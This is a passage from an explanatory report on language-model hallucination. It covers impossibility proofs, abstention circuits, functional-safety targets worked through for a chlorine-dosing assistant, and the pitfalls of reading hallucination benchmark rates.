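Several papers appear to prove that no remedy can fully work. The title of Kalai and Vempala's paper suggests this, but their result is an earlier version of the result about facts seen once, without prompts or abstention. It assumes that the training documents are true and independent of one another, that each contains at most one arbitrary fact, and that falsehoods greatly outnumber facts. It also assumes that no unseen claim is much more likely to be true than any other. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the bound becomes uninformative once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen claims, though a further assumption about probabilities removes this limit.

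The result in "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" applies only to calibrated models. Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, because later training can reduce it while making the model less well calibrated. They cite OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam, where the probabilities the model gave its answers matched its accuracy closely before that training and less closely afterwards.

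*Hallucination is Inevitable* makes the far broader claim that every language model must answer some questions wrongly. Its proof uses diagonalisation, a technique from mathematical logic. It starts with a table that has a row for every model, at every stage of its training, and a column for every possible question. It then defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than what model 1 answers, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than what model 2 answers, and so on down the diagonal. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question, and a variation on the construction makes every model wrong about infinitely many.

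The proof is valid, but its assumptions are far from any practical use. Each question has exactly one correct answer, the models learn only from pairs of questions and answers, and any computable function may determine the correct answers, including one designed to make the models fail. The same reasoning would show that every pocket calculator gives wrong answers under some conceivable definition of arithmetic. The paper concludes that language models without external aids cannot make safety-critical decisions automatically. That is sound advice, but diagonalisation is a weak reason for it, because real questions, such as those about chlorine chemistry, are not constructed to make models fail. The paper also accepts that its theorem does not apply when a system receives outside knowledge, for example from a database.

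*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes a stronger version of the claim, using diagonalisation to argue that every model, however large or well trained, will hallucinate on some queries. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the mathematics but reply that an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. For example, there are infinitely many questions more than a million words long, and no operator will ever ask one. They prove that enough good training data can make the probability of hallucination as small as anyone likes. Their result shows what is possible in principle, and the amount of data required may be impractically large, but it defeats the claim that diagonalisation explains the errors people actually see.

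OpenAI gives the simplest reply, that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain. *Hallucination is Inevitable* anticipates this and argues that a useful model must eventually answer some question outside its training data, and that its answer will be wrong in some possible world. But a plant needs its assistant to be right only in the actual world. For example, a program that held 50 checked equipment settings and answered "not on file" to everything else would never invent a setting.

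It would also be of little use for anything else, which is the main drawback of abstention. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, makes this drawback precise for mathematics. In any sufficiently rich formal theory, a program that always responds, even if only to abstain, and never errs must sometimes abstain on a statement that the theory can prove or disprove. As Imamura notes, this is a worst-case result and does not estimate how often real models err. The chlorine assistant's limit is practical. It can avoid false answers by abstaining whenever it lacks the information, provided that some part of the system can detect that the information is missing.

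### Signals of ignorance inside models

Research on the inner workings of language models suggests that they carry some information about what they know. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found patterns of internal activity that indicate whether a model recognises a person or thing as one it can recall facts about. Artificially strengthening these patterns could make a model refuse questions about things it knew, or invent details about things it did not.

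Models sometimes answer when they should abstain, although their token scores partly separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined ten open models just before each produced the first token of its answer. They compared the model's score for the most likely token that would begin an answer with its score for the most likely token that would begin an abstention. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, the difference (answer score minus abstention score) was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time. Yet on average the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

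The researchers traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small part of each network, typically about 5% of its components. Components that promote answering tend to act in the earlier layers. Those that promote abstaining mostly act later and are often too weak to reverse the earlier effect. Moderately amplifying the abstention components reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions on which they abstained from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even with extreme amplification, the models still answered some unanswerable questions.

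Reading the signals worked better than amplifying them. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate network to decide from the activity of these components whether the model should answer. It decided correctly 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did by themselves, and cut needless abstentions to 12.7%. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a plant has only if it runs an open model. The study also covers only questions that cannot be answered from the available information, such as one about a document with the relevant passage missing. The method therefore offers no protection if the assistant has every measurement it needs and still recommends the wrong dose.

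## Setting the model's role and the failure rate it must meet

A water treatment plant that asks a language model for chlorine doses will sometimes get a wrong one. The error rate the plant can tolerate depends on what it does with the doses, so the first step is to write down what the model is allowed to do.

### What the model may do

In order of increasing authority, a model can find documents, draft text for a person to edit, advise a person who then acts, decide on an action that other equipment carries out, or control equipment continuously. The chlorine assistant advises a person. It would be deciding if its recommended doses went straight to the pump, and controlling if it adjusted the pump every minute.

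A model with little authority can still pose a high risk. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) classifies engineering uses of language models by their impact and by how easily people can observe the model's output, as well as by autonomy. If a model drafts a plant's emergency procedure and an engineer overlooks a false step, every shift may follow that step for years.

The role description should also list the requests the model must refuse. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, describes an assistant that answers questions about configuring clinical research software. A user might ask it for treatment advice, and Zhou counts an answer as a risk even if it is medically correct, because it may breach regulations or the institution's policies.

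Safety engineering still applies when a model's output is called "advice". The International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508 is the main international standard for electronic safety systems. In an overview of the standard, IEC (2022) lists decision-support tools as covered when wrong results affect safety. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats operators as part of the safety system when safety depends on them taking action.

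### From a false statement to harm

Hazard analysts often use a list of guidewords to ask what would happen if each output were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that AI may need new guidewords, such as "is a lie". The assistant's dose could be too high, too low, missing or in the wrong unit, and its explanation could be false or incomplete. The analyst checks whether each of these errors could lead to a hazard.

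One such chain starts overnight, when a storm washes mud into the river, and muddy water uses up more chlorine. At six in the morning the assistant writes that the river has cleared, which nothing in the log supports, and recommends cutting the dose from 2.5 to 1.5 mg/L. The explanation sounds sensible, so the operator lowers the dose. A dose limiter blocks only doses outside a permitted range, so it allows 1.5 mg/L, a normal dose on a clear day. The chlorine left in the treated water falls below 0.5 mg/L. If sewage has also entered the river, disease-causing organisms reach people's taps.

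All the equipment in this chain except the assistant worked as designed. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that many disasters come from unforeseen interactions between parts that each work correctly, and that analysts often miss these interactions because they define the system too narrowly. An analyst who looked only at the assistant would find a false remark about a river and might well rate it harmless.

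The analysis also settles what to count. For the hazard of under-dosing, the plant could define a wrong dose as one that would take the chlorine in the treated water below 0.5 mg/L. A false claim about the river then doesn't count if the dose is right, while an omission does count if it makes the dose wrong. The plant therefore needs a different number from the hallucination rate, and a benchmark score cannot stand in for it. (Overdosing is a separate hazard and needs its own limit.)

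Mistakes at this stage are common. IEC cites an HSE study of 34 incidents involving control systems. The specification was the primary cause in 44% of them, and more than 60% of the failures were present before the system went into service.

### How engineers set targets

IEC 61508 sets targets for safety functions, which are specific protective actions, such as opening a valve within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. Its four safety integrity levels, or SILs, indicate how much a function reduces a risk. In IEC's example, an accident would kill one person about every ten years without a safety function. A function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80, which is within SIL 1, lengthens the interval to about 800 years.

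The standard measures reliability in two ways. For a function that has to act no more than once a year, it uses the probability that the function fails when needed. For a function that acts more often or continuously, it uses dangerous failures per hour. A poster by PR electronics, an instrument maker, sets out both scales.

| Level | Acts at most once a year: failures per demand | Acts more often: dangerous failures per hour |
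|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

The lower limits for SIL 4 match those in the draft third edition of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025). HSE's guidance gives the per-demand limit as one in a million instead of one in 100,000. The guidance page still describes three parts of the standard as drafts, so its figure is probably out of date or a mistake.

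Aviation has the best-known target, one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The US regulation expresses this target in words, requiring that a catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single failure (text as published by CustomsMobile). *System Design and Analysis* (FAA, 2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance on meeting this rule, relates the permitted probability of a failure to its severity. Manufacturers may show compliance in other ways.

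Bloomfield and Rushby derive the limit of about $10^{-9}$ per hour from the principle that a failure condition that could cause a fatal accident should not occur in the whole working life of all aircraft of one type. Modern types make 100 million to a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes each. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the same limit from accident records. Aircraft systems caused roughly four accidents per 10 million hours, and the objective was to get below one. The Federation assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each may occur only once in a billion hours. The limit therefore applies to a single failure condition, and the rate allowed for all of an aircraft's systems together is a hundred times higher.

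### How many wrong doses the plant can accept

Suppose the chlorine assistant makes 50 recommendations a day, or 18,250 a year. Operators miss one wrong dose in ten, the limiter lets through one in 100 of those they miss, and the plant will accept one harmful event per 1,000 years. If $p$ is the share of recommendations that are wrong, then

$$18{,}250 \times p \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{1{,}000},$$

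so $p$ is 1 in 18,250, or one wrong dose a year. The operators catch nine out of ten, so the limiter has to act about once a decade.

One wrong dose a year is about $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$ per hour, which is too frequent for any SIL. HSE lets a plant claim a rate as low as $10^{-5}$ per hour for a control system without treating it as safety-related, so the assistant's requirement is less strict than what a plant may claim for ordinary control equipment. It is still demanding for a language model. In Atta-Duncan's arithmetic tests, the best model got 99.9% of unit conversions right. Dosing is a different task, but the same accuracy there would mean about 18 wrong doses a year.

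The one-in-ten figure for operators matches HSE's typical value for people failing to take the correct action in a well-designed system. HSE thinks one in 100 may be achievable with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. But no alarm sounds when the assistant misdescribes a river, so even one in ten may be too optimistic for this job.

The rule of three, a standard statistical result, gives the number of error-free tests the plant needs to show that the assistant meets its target. If the true rate of wrong doses is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-pn}$. That chance falls to 5% when $n = \ln(20)/p \approx 3/p$. About 55,000 tests without a wrong dose therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than 1 in 18,250. The plant would need three years to collect that many cases in operation.

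The model's authority changes these numbers considerably.

| Role | What can stop a wrong dose | Highest acceptable share of wrong doses | Tests needed with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises 50 times a day | Operator and limiter | 1 in 18,250 | 55,000 |
| Decides 50 times a day | Limiter | 1 in 182,500 | 550,000 |
| Controls the pump every minute | Limiter | 1 in 5.3 million | 16 million |

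The last row is too strict if a single minute at the wrong dose does no harm. The second row also applies to an assistant that officially only advises, if operators accept everything it recommends.

Passing 55,000 tests without a failure is strong evidence only if the tests resemble real use. Bloomfield and Rushby require testers to select cases at random from the conditions the system will meet, and to have a reliable way of judging each result. Tests from 50,000 quiet summer days would reveal little about how the system performs in storms, and 50 near-identical questions from one night shift are not 50 independent tests. Errors in the reference answers also distort the results. If the engineers' own calculation of the right dose is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a perfect assistant will appear to fail about 55 of the 55,000 tests.

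A single failure raises the chlorine requirement from 55,000 tests to about 87,000, a smaller increase than Bloomfield and Rushby suggest when they write that the number of tests becomes "astronomical" once any fail. In practice, however, the plant would probably change the prompt to prevent that failure from recurring, and would then have a different, untested system.

### When the safeguards fail together

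Multiplying one in ten by one in 100 is valid only if the limiter is just as likely to work on the doses that operators miss as on any others. Suppose that 1% of wrong doses come from a faulty flow meter, and that the limiter and the operator both rely on its readings. Neither would stop those doses, which would cause 0.01 harmful events a year, while all other wrong doses together would cause 0.00099. The plant could then expect a harmful event about every 91 years, instead of every 1,000 years as calculated.

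The operator and the limiter can also fail together because a wrong dose looks plausible, which is harder to spot than a shared meter because it doesn't appear on a wiring diagram. For example, both may accept 1.5 mg/L on a muddy morning because it looks normal. The limiter's failure rate of one in 100 has to include such doses, but a rating for its electronics does not cover them. If half of the wrong doses that operators miss are within the permitted range, the limiter's failure rate is at least one in two, and harm follows about every 20 years.

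HSE recommends physically separating protective systems, using different technology, manufacturers or software, and considering any shared power, wiring or maintenance staff. By this standard, a second language model is a doubtful check on the first, since both may have learned the same errors from similar text. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), examined the same problem in conventional software, where engineers sometimes run several separately written programs and assume that they fail independently. If two such programs each fail once in 1,000 cases, they should fail together once in a million. Checking this directly takes about three million tests, and Butler and Finelli conclude that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence for the most critical systems.

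### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

For an adviser with good safeguards, 55,000 tests are laborious but possible. For a catastrophic failure in an aircraft, the equivalent is three billion hours. Another way to see the problem is to ask what a clean record predicts. If a system has run for $n$ hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for a further $t$ hours without failing is about

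$$\frac{n}{n+t}.$$

This follows from treating every failure rate as equally plausible before the test. When $t$ equals $n$, the chance is 50%. Littlewood and Strigini set out this argument in 1993. Bloomfield and Rushby use it to calculate that supporting a rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour takes about a billion hours, or 115,000 years, and more than a century even with 1,000 copies running at once.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in the same year. They also rejected reliability growth models, a popular shortcut that extrapolates from the falling number of failures as programmers correct faults, because these models still require far too much testing.

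Regulators nevertheless certify aircraft software, because engineers also examine how it works. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers who have studied a system's design are 95% confident that it contains no faults. In that case, $n$ hours without failure support a prediction of about $10n$ more failure-free hours. A small first fleet might need 100,000 safe hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing would be enough. That year's experience then supports the prediction for the next year. The safety researcher Koopman objects that early passengers bear more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, but reply that the risk remains tolerable throughout.

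That tenfold gain depends on understanding the design, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning. IEC 61508 raises the same difficulty. It acknowledges that engineers cannot in general put a probability on failures caused by faults in specification or software, but it lets developers claim the target rate if they meet all its requirements for avoiding and controlling such faults. A SIL for software is therefore largely a judgement about how people built it, and developers do not write a language model's weights to a specification.

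The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reprints an international technical report that divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I, and Class II needs additional methods. The report identifies no adequate methods for Class III, except where the AI is so well separated that it cannot affect any safety function. According to the report, deep-learning models are likely to fall mostly into Classes II and III. A general-purpose language model seems to belong in Class III.

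On that reading, a tool that only finds documents might qualify for the exception, but the chlorine assistant would not, because its errors change how often the limiter has to act. That is one of the report's examples of an indirect effect on safety. The 2025 draft of IEC 61508 covers Class I software and, with extra requirements, Class II, but not Class III. The extra requirements are to come from a separate ISO/IEC specification, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, whose part on examples was still a committee draft in April 2026. Voting on the 2026 version of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026.

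### Updates, new inputs and assurance cases

The 55,000 tests apply to one model with one prompt, one set of reference documents and one range of inputs. Zhou warns that a supplier's change of model, an edited prompt or a revised document can alter an assistant's behaviour without any visible change in the host software's code. A newer model may be better on average but still fail some cases that the old one got right.

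Engineers can reuse the recorded cases to test the assistant after an update, because the right dose for a recorded morning does not change. At five seconds per answer, a computer could rerun all 55,000 cases in a little over three days. But if engineers keep adjusting the prompt until the assistant passes those cases, they no longer have a random sample of the job and will need new ones.

Changes in the inputs are harder to handle. If the plant starts drawing water from a second river, passing the old cases again provides no evidence about how the assistant handles water from the new source. Unusual floods, a replacement sensor or a new operator who uses different abbreviations can weaken the evidence in the same way, even though the model hasn't changed.

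An assurance case helps engineers work out which evidence a change has weakened. It is a structured argument that connects a main claim to smaller claims, and those to evidence, and is called a safety case when the main claim concerns safety. At the plant, the main claim would be that under-dosing harms people no more than once in 1,000 years. The smaller claims would cover the assistant's error rate, the operators, the limiter and the independence of all three. If the plant replaces the flow meter, the engineers can see that they must re-examine the claims about the limiter and independence as well as the tests of the assistant.

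The assurance case should also record objections and the answers to them. For example, someone might object that the limiter reads the same meter as the assistant, a problem that no number of successful dose tests would reveal. An assurance case can be well organised and still wrong, so the plant should ask someone outside the project to look for such objections.

Operating records provide a check on the assumed error rate long before anyone is harmed. If the assistant makes an average of one dosing error a year and operators catch 90% of them, they should log about 0.9 catches a year. Five catches in the first year would have a probability of about 0.2% and would be a good reason to withdraw the assistant, even though every safeguard had worked.

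### Who decides what is safe enough

The calculation assumed a limit of one harmful event per 1,000 years, but someone has to choose that limit. In a country with 1,000 similar plants that all just meet it, under-dosed water would harm people somewhere about once a year, even though the limit looks strict for a single plant.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI developers have taken over decisions about acceptable risk and weakened established safety limits. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who held that in a democracy experts should measure risks and society's decision-makers should judge which are acceptable. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of one death a year per 10,000 people, about the risk that people accept in everyday life.

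Their main example is the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. Engineers use a safety case to show that a system meets an existing target, but Google DeepMind's framework uses one to help set the target. Other proposals include a promise that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", but they don't define the term or give a probability. Khlaaf and Myers West are right that nobody could derive an acceptable rate of wrong doses from such a promise. However, these frameworks mainly address misuse and loss of control of general-purpose models. The paper's evidence is mostly about military use and doesn't show that a developer has loosened a limit for an industrial plant.

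A rival approach compares the model with the human practice it would replace. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a threshold because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. They also argue that safety concerns the harm a system does while performing its task, not how well it performs the task. But comparison with existing practice has precedent outside the AI industry. The technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards reprinted lists GAMAB, a French railway principle, among its criteria for accepting risk. Under GAMAB, a new system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces.

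Comparing the assistant with operators working alone can change the decision. Suppose the plant's operators, working alone, choose a wrong dose once a month. With the same limiter, that leads to a harmful event about every eight years. If an assistant produced ten wrong doses a year and operators caught nine of them, it would miss its target by a factor of ten but still reduce the harm by more than 90%. Rejecting it for missing the target would leave the plant's customers at greater risk.

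A model that matches the average operator's failure rate could still cause many failures at once. Operators at 500 plants make different mistakes on different days, but if all the plants use the same model, one faulty update could affect them all on the same morning. Khlaaf and Myers West distinguish the yearly risk to one person from the risk of a single event that kills many, and a comparison with the average operator measures only the first.

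A similar dispute has already arisen over driverless cars. Bloomfield and Rushby put the US rate at slightly more than ten fatal accidents per billion miles, so a limit of one death per billion miles would make driverless cars about ten times safer than human drivers. They doubt that the public would accept even that. Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year, and they quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, as saying that even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore consider a target 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers plausible. They may be right about public opinion, but a regulator who insisted on such a target would have to justify rejecting cars that could prevent 2,880 deaths a year in Germany.

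## Measuring how often a model hallucinates

The water treatment plant can accept at most one wrong dose in 18,250, so it needs to find out how often its assistant gives one. It could start with published benchmarks, but their figures are easy to misread. In December 2026, the model with the most correct answers on a leading test of factual knowledge has a "hallucination rate" of about 57%, while a tiny model, LFM3-1.7B, has a rate of 8%. Both figures are correct, but they don't show which model would be safer at the plant. They depend on the testers' choices, beginning with which questions to ask.

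### Choosing the questions

*AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering, which models answer without documents or a search engine. The paper *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built the first version. An automated agent wrote questions from authoritative publications, then repaired or discarded the ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has several possible answers, so the agent changed it to ask for the Privy Council case decided in 2020.

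The team also tried the questions on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the test difficult. A difficult test shows differences between good models, but its error rate is probably much higher than the rate on everyday questions. Easy textbook questions would give an error rate that is too low.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) points out that real users will not ask the exact questions in a fixed set, and that developers can optimise for those questions. When Artificial Analysis revised its test, it removed the 600 questions it had already published, along with many that had become too easy. It then released a new public sample, on which 86 models scored an average of 0.2 points lower than on the private questions. If later models do much better on the public sample than on the private questions, they have probably trained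 on it.

Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, but models have clearly improved. In 2025, only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested scored above zero on a scale from −100 to 100, and the best scored 4.8. The best model now scores 67, on a version that is harder for most models.

### Splitting answers into claims

Each question in AA-Omniscience asks for a single fact, which makes errors easy to count. The chlorine assistant writes longer answers. Suppose it tells the operator to raise the dose to 2.5 mg/L because rain has made the river dirtier and the chlorine residual has fallen to 0.6 mg/L. That answer makes at least four claims, about the dose, the rain, the river and the residual. If only the rain is invented, one of these four claims is false, but a count by answer would mark the whole answer as false.

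Müller and colleagues describe FActScore, a method that splits a text into small factual claims and checks each against a knowledge base. This locates errors precisely, but padding can distort the result. If the assistant adds six true sentences about chlorine chemistry, its error rate falls from one claim in four to one in ten, although the operator is no safer. Splitting can also separate a claim from its conditions. "Use 2.5 mg/L if the flow stays below 10 million litres a day" may be correct, but "use 2.5 mg/L" alone is wrong when the flow is higher.

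For a safety decision, the share of answers with at least one dangerous error is therefore more useful. Neither count includes omissions, which testers can find only by listing in advance what each answer must mention.

### Deciding what is true

Graders of AA-Omniscience compare each answer with a reference answer and give it one of four marks. One question in the first version asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton. An answer of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. Marking an answer as partially correct is a matter of judgement, and a tester who marked 25 as wrong would report a higher hallucination rate, even though an error of under 1% would be harmless in most drug doses.

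Many questions have no reference answer, so some automatic methods ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement between its answers as a warning sign. These methods miss a mistake that the model makes every time, as Müller and colleagues note. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 hallucination detection methods on two models and found that they flagged openly uncertain responses more readily than confident errors. Operators need more help with confident errors, because they can already see when the assistant is unsure.

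### Checking the grader

Grading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so most large benchmarks use another language model as the grader. Jackson and colleagues compared several candidates with human graders and chose a Gemini model, which agreed with the humans most closely. The current version of their benchmark uses GPT-5.6 Luna. Changing the grader can affect results. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the graders for its wider set of tests in August 2026, scores rose slightly even though the tested models had not changed.

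Graders also make errors. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that language models sometimes mark long, wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics. Graders may also favour text from their own model family. To reduce that bias, Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three models from different companies to grade its test of long office projects.

The damage depends heavily on how rare the errors are. Let $p$ be the true share of wrong answers, $s$ the share of wrong answers that the grader catches, and $f$ the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly rejects. The rate it reports is

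$$p\,s + (1-p)\,f.$$

A grader might catch 90% of wrong answers but also reject 2% of good ones. If 20% of a model's answers are wrong, the measured error rate is 19.6%, which is close enough for most purposes. If 1% are wrong, the measured rate is 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate, and most of the answers the grader rejects are good.

A tester who knows $s$ and $f$ can correct for this, but only if the estimates are accurate. At such a low error rate, the correction would be badly wrong if $f$ were really 1% or 3% instead of 2%. If a plant's operators expect very few errors, engineers should review every answer the grader rejects and a random sample of those it accepts. Human graders can also be biased or lack specialist knowledge, so two engineers should mark the sample separately. Where they disagree, the plant's definition of a wrong dose may well be unclear.

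Detecting a wrong answer is much harder without a reference answer to compare it with. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six automatic detectors on 600 answers from four small models. The best detector rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. Three did worse than chance, tending to rate correct answers as more suspicious. The models were far smaller than today's leading ones, so the exact figures may not carry over, but a plant should test a detector before trusting it.

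### Abstentions and denominators

How often a model abstains depends partly on its instructions. The AA-Omniscience prompt described by Jackson and colleagues instructed models to answer only if confident and to prefer abstaining to being wrong. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should guess if unsure, the share of SimpleQA questions it declined to answer fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and the share it answered wrongly rose from 20.8% to 76.7%.

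After marking, the tester has to choose what to divide the wrong answers by. AA-Omniscience's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. Its "hallucination rate" is

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partially correct} + \text{not attempted}},$$

so correct answers do not appear in the denominator. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it has failed to give the right one.

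Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum setting, answers 79% of questions correctly and has a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so about 12% of its responses are wrong. The other 9% are partial answers or abstentions. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct, which here is 12 out of 21, or about 57%. Both published scores are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. Reading 57% as the share of all responses that are wrong would overstate that share almost fivefold.

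This mistake occurs in print. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news article about an earlier round of tests, defines the rate as wrong answers "divided by total answers". It then gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview 54% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 88%, which can't both be shares of all answers because they add up to 142%. The model gave wrong answers to 88% of the 46% of questions it did not get right, or about 40% of all questions.

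Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of just 4% at its medium setting. The rankings also put a ceiling on its accuracy. Three settings of Fable hold the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Carbon cannot score more than that. If $A$ is its share of correct answers, then

$$A - 0.04(1-A) \le 0.64,$$

which gives an accuracy of at most about 65%, or 66% allowing for rounding. Carbon therefore answers at least 12 percentage points fewer questions correctly than Fable, and wrong answers make up somewhere between 1% and 4% of its total. The table compares the two models per 1,000 questions, assuming for illustration that Carbon gets 60% right.

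| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon, if 60% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 790 | 600 |
| Wrong | 120 | 16 |
| Partial or no answer | 90 | 384 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 12% | 1.6% |
| Wrong, as a share of those not correct | 57% | 4% |
| Wrong, as a share of correct and wrong answers | 13% | 2.6% |

A researcher who checks every answer against a library would probably prefer Fable, which gives 190 more correct answers. An operator who acts on answers without checking them would be better off with Carbon, which gives 104 fewer wrong ones. The last row is closest to the operator's experience, because an operator can't act on an abstention.

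*Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) reported that Carbon was the frontier model least likely to hallucinate, according to benchmarks. That fairly describes the published rate, but the rate alone is a poor basis for choosing a model. Suppose a very small model answered 50 of 1,000 questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 8%, meaning that it answered 8% of the other 950 wrongly instead of abstaining. It would give 76 wrong answers, more than its 50 correct ones. Such a model can still rank near the top by abstaining on nearly everything it doesn't know. Earlier in 2026, a model with about a billion weights had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' list, at 1%.

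Small differences in the rate also mean little. When Google announced Carbon, Franzen (2026) reported in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* that it had a higher hallucination rate than Google's earlier model, Argon. Carbon at its medium setting now ranks just ahead of Argon at its high setting, but both rates round to 4%. Carbon's rate is calculated over at least 1,000 questions, so chance alone could move it by about one percentage point in either direction.

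### Supplied documents and long tasks

The plant's assistant mostly works from shift logs, so its faithfulness to a document matters more than its ability to recall facts from memory. Tests of faithfulness usually produce much lower hallucination rates than tests of recall. In October 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a rate of 0.7% on the software company Vectara's leaderboard, which tests models on summarising supplied documents, according to The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate*. At around the same time, Jackson and colleagues reported rates of 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5 on AA-Omniscience. Most of the gap comes from differences between the tests. Summarising a text in the prompt is easier than recalling obscure facts, and AA-Omniscience excludes correct answers from the denominator of its rate.

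GDP.pdf is a more demanding document test, with 100 professional tasks based on 4,592 pages of text, tables and charts. Experts wrote 1,275 criteria for the answers, an average of about 13 per task, and Artificial Analysis (2026) gives credit only if an answer meets every criterion for its task. A model that met each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about half of the tasks.

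But the grader receives only the answer and one criterion at a time, without the source document. A model fails the task if its answer omits a required fact, so the test is good at catching omissions. An invented statement may go unpenalized if no criterion covers it. Harvey LAB-AA, Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark, addresses this problem by checking each piece of work against its source documents. Any material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero, even if the work meets every other requirement.

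Hallucination is also harder to measure in long tasks, because a false belief at one step can spoil everything after it, or the model may notice and correct it. Most tests therefore mark only the final result. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Carbon scored 64% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which models carry out technical work on a computer and pass a task only if the result passes every check. The score does not distinguish between possible causes of the other 36%, such as inventing a file's contents, writing faulty code or running out of time.

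The best model for recalling facts may not be the best for long tasks. On AA-Briefcase, which simulates office projects lasting several weeks, Carbon scored 1,609 and trailed several models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1,678. Those scores also include the quality of analysis and presentation, so they do not show which model invents more. Both rankings are of little use to a plant that wants faithful summaries of its logs.

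### Stating a penalty for errors

The net score treats one wrong answer as exactly as bad as one correct answer is good. That may suit a quiz, but not a chlorine dose. A more general rule gives one point for a correct answer, nothing for an abstention and minus $L$ points for an error. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$p - L(1-p),$$

which is above zero only when $p > L/(1+L)$. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50% sure. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75% and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. If a plant considers a wrong dose 999 times as bad as a right one is useful, the assistant should be more than 99.9% sure.

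In the table, Fable has 190 more correct answers than Carbon and 104 more wrong ones, so under the rule Carbon scores higher once the penalty for an error exceeds about 1.8 points. If Carbon's real accuracy were 40%, that threshold would be about four points. In both cases, a plant that considers an error ten times as bad as a correct answer is good should prefer Carbon, at least for questions like these.

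For decades, testers have deducted marks for errors. Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the penalty in the question, and they tested this on SimpleQA with four models that were current in late 2025. The table gives their results in points per 100 questions when one point is deducted for each error.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Score, penalty not stated | Score, penalty stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
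| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 7 | 14 |

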